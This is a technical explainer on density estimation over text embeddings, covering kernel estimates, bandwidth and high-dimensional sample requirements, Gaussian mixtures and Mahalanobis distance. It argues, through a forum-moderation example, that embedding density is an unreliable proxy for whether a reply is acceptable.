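# Density estimation in embedding spaces and why density is an unreliable measure of acceptability

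## What a density score is and how it is used to accept or reject

Density estimation means inferring from a finite sample how probability is distributed over the space the sample came from. In machine learning, researchers often apply it to embeddings. An embedding is the vector of numbers that a neural network called an encoder assigns to an input such as a sentence or an image. Encoders tend to give similar inputs nearby vectors, so a set of similar inputs forms a crowded region. An estimator fitted to those vectors returns a density for any point, which is a number measuring how crowded the space is there. Engineers use that number to accept, reject or rank new inputs.

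People have long used density scores to catch unfamiliar inputs before a model acts on them. RBC Borealis, the research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, gives the example of a classifier trained on English restaurant reviews, which should not process a review in Hungarian. Density scores can also filter training data, and *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, notes that people often clean data sets this way. Researchers who edit a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, can use density to check that the edited values stay within the range that ordinary text produces. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) uses density instead of human preference labels to train language models towards replies that resemble what an online community has already accepted.

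A density score only has to detect that the Hungarian review is unlike the training data in order to flag it, but it has to predict whether people would approve of a reply in order to replace a preference label.

### From a sentence to a log density

Suppose the moderators of a cooking forum want to screen replies automatically, and someone posts "Rest the dough for an hour before you roll it." An encoder turns the reply into 768 numbers, a common size for text encoders. No single number has a readable meaning, but replies with similar meanings should be close together in the embedding space. "Let pastry stand before rolling it out" should therefore be close to the original, although the two share few words.

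The encoder limits which differences between replies can affect the score, because two replies with the same vector get the same score from any estimator. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about image classifiers. If a network is trained only to tell trucks from cars, its training does not require it to learn what separates a dog from either, so a dog may end up among the trucks. On the forum, two replies might differ only in the cooking temperature they give for chicken, with one of them dangerous. Their wording is nearly identical, so their vectors may be too.

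Next the moderators collect, say, 10,000 past replies to compare with the new one, run each through the same encoder, and fit an estimator to the resulting reference vectors. A kernel density estimate (KDE) places a small bump on every reference vector and averages the bumps. A Gaussian mixture models the distribution of the vectors as a weighted sum of bell-shaped components. A normalising flow is an invertible network that maps the vectors to a simple distribution, from which one can compute the density of the original vector. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, includes detectors of all three kinds: a KDE, mixtures of 1 to 128 components, and a flow with eight layers. For the KDE and the flow, it reports the negative logarithm of the density, so a high score marks an unusual input. The minus sign is a convention, and without it a higher score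 means a more crowded region.

The estimator might return a log density of 1,210 for the dough reply. Most people expect probability-related numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so this figure needs some explanation.

### Why a density can exceed 1

A density is probability per unit of volume. In one dimension, volume is just length. Suppose the first coordinate of the embedding always falls between 0.1 and 0.3, with every value in that range equally likely. The total probability, which must equal 1, lies over a width of 0.2, so the density is 1 / 0.2 = 5 throughout the range. Five is not a probability. To get one, choose an interval and take the area under the curve: the probability that the coordinate falls between 0.15 and 0.17 is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The probability that it equals 0.16 exactly is zero, because a single point has no width. Where the density p(x) varies from place to place, the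 area becomes an integral:

P(a < x < b) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from a to b.

If we replace the flat range with a Gaussian curve whose standard deviation is 0.05, the peak density is about 7.98. If all 768 coordinates followed this curve independently, the density at the centre would be the product of 768 of these factors, a number with 693 digits. Software therefore uses the log density, the natural logarithm of the density, which turns the product into a sum and is measured in nats. Each coordinate contributes about 2.08 nats at the peak, for a total of roughly 1,595, so a log density of 1,210 is unremarkable. Whether it is high or low for a forum reply depends on how other replies score with the same encoder and estimator.

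Many papers use "likelihood" to mean the density or probability that a fitted model assigns to an input. In statistics, the word strictly means a function of a model's parameters with the data held fixed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out the discrepancy in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* and keep the looser sense, which covers both probabilities and densities. A language model that predicts text word by word assigns probabilities to discrete sequences, so its likelihoods never exceed 1. The likelihood from a normalising flow is a density, which can exceed 1.

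### From a log density to a decision

The simplest decision rule is a threshold. Suppose the moderators score 1,000 replies that they left out of the fitting and find that 95 per cent lie above 1,180 nats. They adopt 1,180 as the cut-off. The dough reply passes at 1,210, and a reply at 1,100 is discarded or sent to a human moderator. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule, which rejects an input x as out-of-distribution if its log density, log p(x), is below a threshold k. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same one.

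The idea that low density marks novelty goes back at least to the 1990s. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identifies novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of error in industrial neural networks. It describes a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and demonstrates it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the formal version of the task, finding points with low likelihood under the training distribution. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) fits a growing Gaussian mixture to the "normal" states of a medical signal and uses a novelty threshold to detect epileptic seizures.

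Bishop was concerned with the network's reliability, so a novel input was a reason to trust its output less, even if the input itself was flawless. A familiar input did not guarantee a correct output either. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, expects most misclassifications where the classes overlap, and density there can be as high as anywhere else. For those cases the paper describes a separate rejection rule based on class probabilities rather than density. In its original setting, then, low density was a warning about one source of error among several. Treating high density as a mark of approval is a much larger claim, because it reverses the inference and applies it to the merit of an input instead of the reliability of a model.

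The moderators' rule will reject about 5 per cent of ordinary replies, because they chose the threshold to do so. They can't tell how many unwanted replies it will accept, because they set the threshold without using any. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, stress that measuring both error rates requires labelled data. They add that the serious uncertainty comes from any mismatch between those labelled data and the data the filter meets in practice.

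The choice of threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Bishop's 1995 paper separates inference, which estimates probabilities, from decision, which must also account for the consequences of mistakes. In its medical screening example, a patient whose tumour is classified as normal may die, while the opposite mistake leads to unnecessary tests. A density estimate does not include these consequences. Moderators of a forum on home canning, where bad advice can cause botulism, have good reason to be stricter than moderators of a forum on cake decoration, even if the two sets of log densities look the same.

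Ranking outputs by density requires no threshold. Suppose a language model drafts two answers to the same question, and they score 1,210 and 1,190 nats. The answer that scores 1,210 ranks first. Gerard and Volkova use such rankings to build pairs of preferred and dispreferred replies, which standard training methods otherwise take from human annotators. The gap of 20 nats means that the density at the first answer's vector is e^20, or nearly 500 million, times the density at the second's. This ratio doesn't measure how much better the first answer is, and nothing in the estimate shows that it is better at all.

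Researchers usually judge a ranking by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve shows the share of positive cases that score above it against the share of negative cases that do. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if members liked three replies that scored 1,230, 1,210 and 1,185 nats and disliked two that scored 1,200 and 1,150, there are six ways to pair a liked reply with a disliked one. The liked reply scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

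### Common, typical, good and acceptable

An AUROC depends on the labels used to compute it. The same log density might separate forum replies from news articles almost perfectly but barely separate liked replies from disliked ones. People still use log density to answer at least four different questions.

An item is common if items close to it occur often. Density comes closest to measuring this, although frequency has to be measured over a region around the item, not just at a point.

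An item is typical of its source if it could plausibly have been drawn from wherever the reference data came from. OOD detection tries to determine this. Typicality can differ from frequency, because nearly all draws may fall in a region, the typical set, that excludes the point of highest density. The two can also differ where density is low. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection on the ground that an odd item in a sparse region may still have come from the training distribution.

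A reply is good if its advice is correct, clear and useful to the person who asked. Frequency indicates quality only to the extent that the source produces more good items than bad ones of the same kind.

An item is acceptable if the relevant people would judge it good enough or permissible. Their judgment depends on who they are and where they encounter the item. Gerard and Volkova observe that a question about weight loss needs a different kind of reply on a medical advice forum, in a peer support group and in an academic discussion, even though the underlying facts are the same. A high-quality item can also be unacceptable, as when someone asks for a halal menu and gets an excellent recipe for roast pork.

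Suppose the cooking forum's reference set contains every reply ever posted. "Just google it" and its variants appear thousands of times, so their vectors lie in a dense region and score well, even though moderators delete these replies on sight. Then someone asks how to make tortillas from dried maize. The best answer comes from an experienced cook, who explains how to simmer the kernels with slaked lime and soak them overnight. Because only two earlier replies touch on the subject, the answer's log density falls below the cutoff of 1,180 and the filter rejects it.

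One remedy is to fit the estimator only to accepted replies, which gives an "acceptance density". This helps with "Just google it" if the moderators rejected most earlier instances of it. It does little for the maize reply, which is rare among accepted replies too.

A better formula for the score would not remove the difficulty entirely. Zhang and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that any score computed from a single input does no better than guessing on some distributions other than the source, even if the score uses the true density. Intuitively, a score reduces many dimensions to one number, so inputs that differ only in the lost directions get the same score. Whoever builds a filter therefore has to specify which inputs it should catch. For acceptability, people have to supply that information at some point, either through explicit labels or through what they chose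 to keep.

### What must hold for density to track acceptability

Gerard and Volkova rely on the second route and state their assumption openly. They suppose that the replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences, so that the densest reply is also the one with the highest expected preference. They also warn against reading acceptance as endorsement or consent, because moderation, the design of the platform and unequal power all affect what survives. Their assumption depends on an encoder that keeps apart the things people judge differently. It also depends on a chain of further conditions:

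1. The reference set is large enough for the number of dimensions, so that the estimate lies close to the true density and does not merely echo the particular items in the sample.
2. The shape that the estimator imposes, such as a sum of bell curves, suits the way the embeddings actually lie.
3. A flexible model such as a normalising flow gives low density to regions where it had no training data, as well as high density to regions where it had plenty.
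4. Unfamiliar inputs, including very simple ones, score below familiar ones. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption when researchers score inputs by log-likelihood.
5. The ranking reflects the items themselves and would survive a change in the coordinates that describe them.
6. Items are frequent in the reference data because people accept them, and not because such items were easier to collect.
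7. Among the items people actually have to choose between, they prefer the ones in denser regions.
8. The link between density and approval persists once a language model trains on the score and begins to produce replies unlike any that a member of the community wrote.

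## Kernel density estimates and the number of samples they need

The first condition on that list is a reference set large enough for the number of dimensions. A kernel density estimate is a good way to test this condition because an engineer chooses little besides the width of the kernel.

For n reference vectors x_1, ..., x_n in d dimensions, the estimate at a point x is

p̂(x) = (1 / (n h^d)) × Σ K((x − x_i) / h), summed over all n reference vectors.

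Here h is the bandwidth and K is the kernel, the function that gives each bump its shape. K is usually the Gaussian K(u) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|u|²/2), where |u| is the length of the vector u. Dividing by h^d keeps the volume under each bump equal to 1 as the bump widens, and dividing by n turns the sum into an average. *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (Silverman, 1986) traces estimates of this general kind to Fix and Hodges, who in 1951 wanted to classify data without assuming a rigid shape for each class's distribution. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017) reports that the choice of kernel changes the error only by a constant, and that the difference among common kernels is generally very small.

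With three reference points on a line, at 1, 2 and 5, and a bandwidth of 1, the density at x = 2 is the average height of the standard bell curve at the distances from x to each point. Those distances are 1, 0 and 3, and the heights are 0.242, 0.399 and 0.004, so the density is 0.215. At x = 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5, the density is 0.092. Reducing the bandwidth to 0.1 raises the density at 2 to 1.33, almost all of it from the point at 2, and lowers the density at 3.5 to below 10^−48. With the same data, the bandwidth determines whether x = 3.5 looks uncommon or impossible.

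### Bias, variance and the best bandwidth

Two kinds of error pull the bandwidth in opposite directions. Wide bumps blur the density, so the estimate is too low on peaks and too high in valleys. To see by how much, average the estimate over all the samples one might have drawn:

E[p̂(x)] = ∫ K(u) p(x − hu) du.

If p has two derivatives, we can approximate the bias by expanding p(x − hu) in powers of h. The term in h cancels because the kernel is symmetric, and the term in h² leaves a bias of about (h²/2) ∇²p(x), where ∇²p is the sum of the second derivatives of p and measures its curvature.

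Narrow bumps cause the other error. Only reference points within roughly h of x contribute much, and a region of that size has a volume proportional to h^d, so the number of useful points is proportional to n h^d. The variance of the estimate is about p(x) ∫K² / (n h^d). Adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of the form

A h⁴ + B / (n h^d),

where A and B depend on the density and the kernel but not on n or h. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = (dB / 4An)^(1/(d+4)). With that bandwidth both terms shrink in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)).

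The exponent for the mean squared error is −4/5 in one dimension, close to the −1 for estimating a simple average, but −4/772 in 768 dimensions. The root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as the density, shrinks as n^(−2/(d+4)), so halving it takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as much data. That factor is about 5.7 in one dimension, 128 in ten, and 2^386, or roughly 10^116, for the forum's 768-dimensional embeddings.

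*Density Estimation*, a set of course notes from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a theorem that no estimator can achieve a faster rate across all densities with this degree of smoothness. A faster rate requires further assumptions about the data, such as that they have a simple shape or vary in only a small number of directions.

### How quickly the required sample grows

A rate gives only the proportional benefit of more data, but Silverman's book also has an often-reproduced table of actual sample sizes. It covers an easy case, in which the true density is a standard Gaussian, the kernel is Gaussian, and the bandwidth is optimal at the origin. To keep the relative mean squared error at the origin, E[(p̂(0) − p(0))²] / p(0)², below 0.1, you need 4 points in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five, and about 842,000 in ten.

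*The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, finds a similar pattern with a different measure. It uses the convergence rate alone to calculate how many points in d dimensions give the same error bound as 100 points in one dimension. The answer is 100^((d+4)/5), which is 631 for three dimensions and 63,096 for eight.

With 10,000 past replies, the forum's moderators would meet Silverman's criterion in six dimensions (2,790 points) but not in seven (10,700). The relative error for a Gaussian has an exact formula, so one can extend the table to higher dimensions. Meeting the criterion takes about 2 × 10^13 points in 20 dimensions, and in 768 dimensions the number of points has more than 1,000 digits.

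The criterion is severe in that Silverman's table measures accuracy at the origin. The origin is the peak of a Gaussian density, but in high dimensions almost no samples, and so hardly any replies, fall near it. A moderator cares more about accuracy at the points where replies lie, which depends on the distances between those points.

### Distances in 768 dimensions

Suppose the embeddings follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions. The difference between two random vectors has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them is a sum of 768 independent terms that average 2 each. The sum has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of about 78, so nearly every pair is between 37 and 41 units apart. Mathematicians call this concentration of distances, and it happens because random variation in the separate coordinates largely cancels out.

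When the data vary equally in d independent directions, the standard deviation of the squared distance between points is √(2/d) times the mean. In one dimension that is 141 per cent of the mean, so some points are much closer than others. In 768 dimensions it is 5 per cent, and the closest of 10,000 reference replies to a new reply is typically only about 8 per cent closer than average.

A Gaussian kernel weights each reference reply by exp(−(squared distance) / 2h²), so the bandwidth h determines whether these small relative differences become huge or negligible differences in weight. The ratio of two weights depends on the absolute gap between the squared distances. This gap is typically about 11 for the closest and second-closest replies, so with h = 1 the closest gets e^5.5, or about 245, times the weight of the second. The other 9,998 replies add little, so the density estimate mostly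 measures the distance to a single reference reply, which might be there by luck.

The estimated density is also far too low. At a typical point, the true log density is about −1,090 nats, but the estimate with h = 1 is around −1,360 nats.

For high-dimensional data with standard deviation 1 in each dimension, a common rule of thumb gives a bandwidth near 1. The rule picks the bandwidth that would be best if the data were Gaussian. Sheather (2004) traces it to work on histograms by Deheuvels in 1977 and Scott in 1979, and credits Silverman with popularizing it for kernel estimates. For n points in d dimensions, the rule sets the bandwidth to h = (4 / ((d+2) n))^(1/(d+4)). This gives 0.98 for 10,000 points in 768 dimensions. Collecting a million times as many replies would lower it only to 0.96.

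### The median heuristic

Another popular rule, the median heuristic, sets h to the median distance between pairs of reference points. Gerard and Volkova's method for training language models uses a kernel estimate with a similar bandwidth, and a later section describes it. In the Gaussian example, the median distance is about 39.2. A reference point at the average squared distance then gets a weight of exp(−1,536 / (2 × 1,536)) = e^(−0.5), or 0.607, and the other weights vary by only about 2 per cent around that, so every reply in the reference set has nearly the same influence on the score, however different it is from the new one.

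The score then reduces to something much simpler. Write s_i = |x − x_i|² / 2h², so that, apart from a constant, the log density is the logarithm of the average of exp(−s_i). When the s_i are close together, that logarithm has the expansion

log average(exp(−s_i)) = −(mean of s_i) + ½ (variance of s_i) − ...

The mean squared distance from x to the reference points equals |x − m|² + T, where m is the mean of the reference points and T is their average squared distance from m. T does not depend on x. To leading order, then,

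log p̂(x) ≈ constant − |x − m|² / 2h².

So the estimate ranks replies by their distance from the mean of the reference set. A moderator could keep only the mean of the 10,000 vectors and get almost the same order. Replies also score higher the closer they are to the mean of everything on the forum, even though in the Gaussian example no reply is near that mean and a typical one is about 27.7 units away.

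This approximation breaks down when the variance term is large. In a direction where the reference points have variance λ, the term weakens the penalty on distance from the mean by a fraction of about λ/h². When distances concentrate, the median heuristic makes h² about twice the total variance, so with 768 directions of equal variance the fraction is 1/1,536. If one direction held nearly all the variance of Gaussian data, h² would be only about 0.91 times that variance. The fraction would then be about 1.1, more than the whole penalty, so the later terms in the expansion could not be ignored. Data with a low intrinsic dimension (few directions of local variation) are therefore an exception, but only when the dimension is very low. With 20 directions of equal variance, a reference point one standard deviation closer than average still gets only about 1.4 times the weight of one that is one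 standard deviation farther away.

Clusters can also break the approximation, depending on their sizes. If one tight cluster holds three-quarters of the replies and another holds the rest, 62.5 per cent of all pairs lie within a cluster, so the median distance is one between replies in the same cluster. The other cluster then contributes almost nothing to a reply's score, and within each cluster the score behaves like distance from that cluster's mean.

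With three equal clusters the result is worse, because the estimated density is highest at a point where there are no replies. Suppose replies about baking, grilling and canning form tight groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Two-thirds of the pairs link different groups, so h equals the side of the triangle. The average weight at a corner is (1 + 2e^(−0.5)) / 3 = 0.738. At the empty centre, where the squared distance to each corner is h²/3, the average weight is e^(−1/6) = 0.846.

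### Why the best bandwidth still relies on a few neighbours

A bandwidth between 1 and 39 might avoid both problems. Biroli and Mézard (2024) studied this question in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, using tools from the physics of disordered materials. Classical theory holds d fixed while n grows without limit, but Biroli and Mézard let both grow while the ratio α = (log n)/d stays fixed, which is closer to how embeddings are used. For 10,000 points in 768 dimensions, α is 0.012.

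They found three regimes, separated by sharp transitions in the bandwidth. The thresholds fall as α rises, so more data allow narrower bumps. Putting the forum's numbers into their equations for standard Gaussian data gives transitions near 3.14 and 2.65:

| Bandwidth | What makes up the sum | How the estimate varies between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3.14 | Very many small contributions | Gaussian fluctuations around the expected value, as in classical theory |
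| 2.65 to 3.14 | Many contributions, with rare large ones | Usually close to the expected value, but rare samples inflate the variance |
| Below 2.65 | A handful of the nearest points | Usually far below the expected value, which very rare samples pull up |

In the top regime the estimate is stable, but the density it estimates is heavily blurred. Someone who repeated the calculation with another 10,000 replies would get nearly the same answer and might mistake that for accuracy. In the bottom regime the average estimate over possible reference sets is misleading. For 768 dimensions and h = 1, it exceeds the typical estimate by a factor of around e^195, because extremely rare reference sets include a point right next to x. Squared error, which classical theory minimises, depends on such averages.

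Biroli and Mézard show the change in a small simulation. They drew 164 points in 51 dimensions, estimated the density at one fixed point, and repeated this with 100,000 different reference sets. With h = 3, the log estimates gathered around the logarithm of the expected value. With h = 0.9, close to the best bandwidth by squared error, they gathered around a different value, and the estimates had a heavy tail whose theoretical limit has no finite mean. The theory also predicts that in this case the sum of the squared weights, which measures how unevenly the reference points share the weight, should average about 0.56. This is equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted points out of 164.

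Biroli and Mézard choose the bandwidth by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average gap between the true and the estimated log density at points drawn from the true distribution. They prefer it to squared error because atypical samples distort squared error in high dimensions. The Carnegie Mellon notes advise against the divergence because the tails of the densities dominate it. For a filter that compares log densities, Biroli and Mézard's argument is more relevant, since the divergence measures error on the scale the filter uses and at the points where inputs occur.

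In the cases they analysed, including Gaussian data, the best bandwidth lies in the bottom regime. For the forum's numbers it is about 1.28. So even the optimal estimate depends on a few neighbours, and its log density is still too low by roughly 200 nats on average. They tested the theory on 10,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, using 200 new points to measure the divergence, and the results agreed very well with the theory for three kernels.

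An error of 200 nats would not change a ranking if it were the same for every reply, but part of it varies. The smallest squared distance from a fixed point fluctuates by about 20 units between reference sets, which changes the estimated log density by about 6 nats at this bandwidth. Real differences in density among typical points spread the estimates by about 11 nats. The ranking therefore carries information even here, but with considerable random error. Gaussian data are a favourable case because a point's density depends only on its distance from the centre.

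### Low intrinsic dimension

The main objection to these sample requirements is that embeddings do not fill their 768 dimensions. If the vectors lie on or near a curved surface with only 20 dimensions, the formulas should use 20 as the dimension.

The statistical theory supports the reply if its premise holds. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (Kendrick, 2025) explains why the ordinary formula fails on a surface. A surface has no volume in the larger space, so as the sample grows and the bumps shrink, the estimate tends to infinity on the surface and zero off it. Dividing by h^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of coordinates, corrects this. The mean squared error then shrinks as n^(−4/(d+4)) with the smaller d. Proofs for this estimator on smooth surfaces, or manifolds, appeared in 2005 for a known manifold, in 2009 for an unknown manifold of known dimension,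 and around 2020 for cases where the dimension may also be unknown.

For a fixed bandwidth, changing the divisor multiplies every density by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The gain comes from using narrower bumps that still contain enough neighbours. If the data vary equally in 20 independent directions, Biroli and Mézard's formula gives a best bandwidth of about 0.65 for 10,000 points and an average shortfall below 1 nat, compared with 200 nats in 768 dimensions. The theory describes the limit of large d, and 20 is small, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the improvement. The median heuristic loses most of this improvement because its bandwidth stays as wide as the whole data set.

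It is less clear whether embeddings satisfy the premise. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Cho and Ohki, 2025) estimated the dimension of the vectors that language models assign to tokens, the words and word fragments they take as input. The estimates were often well below the number of coordinates, and this redundancy grew with model size. But such an estimator returns a number for any set of points, whether or not the set has the smooth structure that the theorems require.

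Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested for that structure directly in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^d. They tested whether the number of neighbouring tokens grows with r as it would on a manifold or on a fibre bundle, a somewhat looser structure that also allows for spread around the surface. In several open-source language models, the test frequently rejected both. A failure to reject at a given token would not show that its neighbourhood is smooth.

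The two findings are compatible because a set can be thin in most directions and still have corners, branches and pieces of different dimension. Both concern a fixed vocabulary of token vectors, but a sentence encoder processes an open-ended range of texts through many layers. Its outputs might form a smoother set, or one that breaks into separate pieces for different topics.

Kendrick calls the manifold assumption very strong and points out that vectors with mostly zero entries, for example, do not form a manifold. Kendrick also proves convergence for rectifiable sets, which countably many smooth-enough pieces can cover, apart from a negligible remainder. If the set is smooth almost everywhere, the rate is the same as on a manifold, so corners and branches do not worsen it. Pieces of different dimension are more of a problem, because the estimator needs a single dimension d. If templated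 replies vary in 2 directions and free-form advice in 20, one density is probability per unit of area and the other is probability per unit of 20-dimensional volume, so the two cannot be compared directly.

### Using fewer coordinates

Other methods assume that only some of the coordinates matter. *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard, 2021) gives each coordinate its own bandwidth. The basic procedure starts with wide bumps and measures how strongly the estimate at x responds to a small change in each bandwidth. It keeps narrowing the bump in a coordinate as long as the response exceeds a threshold that allows for random noise. This can stop too early when the response passes through zero, so the paper also presents a variant that avoids the problem. If the density near x depends on only r of the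 d coordinates, the error shrinks almost as fast as it would in r dimensions, and the computing time grows in proportion to d n log n.

Nishida (2026), in *Sparse Variable Sharpening in High-Dimensional Kernel Density Estimation*, models a subset of the coordinates jointly and treats the rest as independent, multiplying in a separate one-dimensional estimate for each. A genetic algorithm searches for the best subset. Because the method ignores every dependence that involves a coordinate outside the subset, it has an error, E, that more data cannot remove. The full kernel estimate has no such permanent error, so it becomes more accurate once the sample is large enough. Nishida gives an approximate sample size at which this happens, (C/E)^((d+4)/4), where C is the constant in front of the full estimate's rate. If C were only twice E, that sample size in 768 dimensions would be 2^193, or about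 10^58 points. The approximation could therefore be more accurate than the full estimate for any reference set that a forum could collect.

Both methods are poorly suited to embeddings. An encoder usually spreads a distinction such as polite versus rude over many coordinates, so a density that depends on only 20 directions may still depend on all 768 coordinates. Engineers can first rotate the space and keep only the directions in which the data vary most, but variation is a poor guide to importance. If the cooking temperature of chicken accounts for very little of the variation among replies, this step would discard the one direction that separates safe advice from dangerous advice.

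### Nearest-neighbour scores

Since a good kernel estimate in high dimensions relies on a few neighbours anyway, one can measure the distance to them directly. Let r_k(x) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest reference point. A ball of that radius holds k of the n points, so a natural density estimate is

p̂(x) = k / (n V_d r_k(x)^d),

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Its logarithm is a constant minus d log r_k(x), so ranking by density is the same as ranking by distance, and the constant never has to be computed. The choice of k replaces the choice of h. It also adapts to the surroundings, because the ball is small where data are plentiful and large where they are scarce. Silverman describes the weakness of a fixed bandwidth here: it produces spurious bumps in the sparse tails of a distribution, and smoothing them away blurs the main part.

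Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They took the vector from the layer just before the classifier's output, scaled it to length 1, and flagged an image if its vector was too far from the k-th nearest training vector. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. About 25 percentage points fewer unfamiliar images passed than with a strong competing method based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean in units of the data's spread.

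The result does not require an accurate density. An image from a wholly different source is far from all the training vectors, so its nearest neighbour is distant whichever images are in the reference set. Performance drops when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compares dozens of detectors under the same conditions, tests the two cases separately. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the nearest-neighbour score has an AUROC of about 0.90 on clearly different images, such as close-ups of textures, and about 0.71 on images of new classes that look much like the old ones. Telling liked from disliked replies to the same forum question is much closer to the second case, since both kinds use the same vocabulary and come from the same members.

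## Gaussian mixtures and Mahalanobis distance

A kernel estimate needs enormous samples because it assumes almost nothing about the shape of the density. A Gaussian mixture assumes much more. With K components, its density is

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k), summed over k = 1, ..., K.

The weights π_k are positive and add up to 1. Each component has a mean μ_k, which marks its centre, and a covariance matrix C_k, which gives its spread in every direction. N is the Gaussian density

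N(x; μ, C) = (2π)^(−d/2) |C|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where |C| is the determinant of C. A Gaussian kernel estimate is the special case with one component on every reference vector, equal weights, and the same covariance h²I throughout, where I is the identity matrix. A mixture usually has far fewer components, perhaps one for each topic on the cooking forum, and their shapes come from the data.

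### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

If every reply had a topic label, the moderators could compute a mean and a covariance for each topic and stop there. Without labels they can use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and refitting the components. The expectation step computes the share of reply i that belongs to component k:

r_ik = π_k N(x_i; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x_i; μ_j, C_j).

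The maximisation step treats these shares as fractional counts. With n_k = Σ_i r_ik, it sets

- π_k = n_k / n
- μ_k = (1/n_k) Σ_i r_ik x_i
- C_k = (1/n_k) Σ_i r_ik (x_i − μ_k)(x_i − μ_k)ᵀ

Running both steps once never lowers the likelihood of the reference data, but the procedure can converge to a local maximum that depends on the starting values.

Suppose we fit two components to the three points from the kernel example, at 1, 2 and 5, starting the components at 1 and 5 with variance 1 and equal weights. The expectation step assigns 98 per cent of the point at 2 to the first component, whose mean then moves to 1.50. The second component is left with almost only the point at 5, so its variance drops to 0.16, then to about 2 × 10^−11 after one more round.

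The collapse happens because the likelihood has no upper limit. If a component is centered on one data point, shrinking its variance raises the density there without bound. The other component keeps the density at the remaining points above zero, so the product of all the densities also grows without bound. In 768 dimensions, a component can collapse even when it covers as many as 768 points, because they always leave at least one direction around their mean with no variation, which makes the determinant of its covariance matrix zero. Each component therefore needs at least 769 replies of its own, so 10,000 replies can support at most 13 components. Software usually prevents the collapse by adding a small constant to every variance, and that constant then partly determines the density.

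### What each kind of covariance assumes

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so in d dimensions it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or 295,296 when d = 768. A mixture of ten components with full covariances has about 2.96 million parameters, including the means and weights, while the forum's 10,000 vectors contain 7.68 million numbers. Engineers therefore restrict the covariance in one of several ways.

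| Covariance | Free entries | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 295,296 per component | Each component is Gaussian |
| Diagonal | 768 per component | Coordinates are uncorrelated within a component |
| Shared | 295,296 in total | All components have the same size, shape and orientation |
| Shrunken | 295,296 per component, pulled towards a simple target | The sample exaggerates the differences between directions |
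| Low-rank, with 20 directions plus noise | 15,171 per component | Correlated variation lies in 20 directions, and the rest is equal noise |

The shared-covariance form is the usual choice for image classifiers, where each class gets its own mean. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, tested the assumption that all classes have the same covariance on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They found that the real class covariances differed systematically more than simulated matrices that varied only through sampling noise. Some classes also varied more than average in nearly every direction, and others less.

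So a shared covariance is wrong for these data, but a separate full covariance for each class is hard to estimate. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, fewer than two per dimension for a network with 768 features. Linderman and colleagues tried a compromise in which each class has its own covariance but a prior pulls it towards the average. Even this could overfit high-dimensional embeddings, so they also tested versions with diagonal covariances.

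### From log density to Mahalanobis distance

The logarithm of a Gaussian density has three parts:

log N(x; μ, C) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½ log |C| − ½ M²(x), where M²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ).

M is the Mahalanobis distance. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving 0.5 from the mean adds 0.25 to M² in the first direction and 25 in the second.

For a single Gaussian, only M² depends on x, so density and distance rank inputs in the same order. The log-determinant, log |C|, matters when components differ in spread. Suppose replies about canning have half the standard deviation of replies about baking in all 768 directions. At the same Mahalanobis distance from its own centre, a canning reply has a log-density 768 × log 2, or about 532 nats, higher than a baking reply. A mixture density would rank nearly every canning reply above nearly every baking reply, only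 because people write about canning more uniformly.

With a shared covariance, the determinants are equal and this advantage disappears. Lee and colleagues proposed the standard Mahalanobis score in 2018. It uses one mean per class and a shared covariance, and takes the smallest M² over the classes. A large value indicates an unfamiliar input.

### Errors in a 768-dimensional covariance

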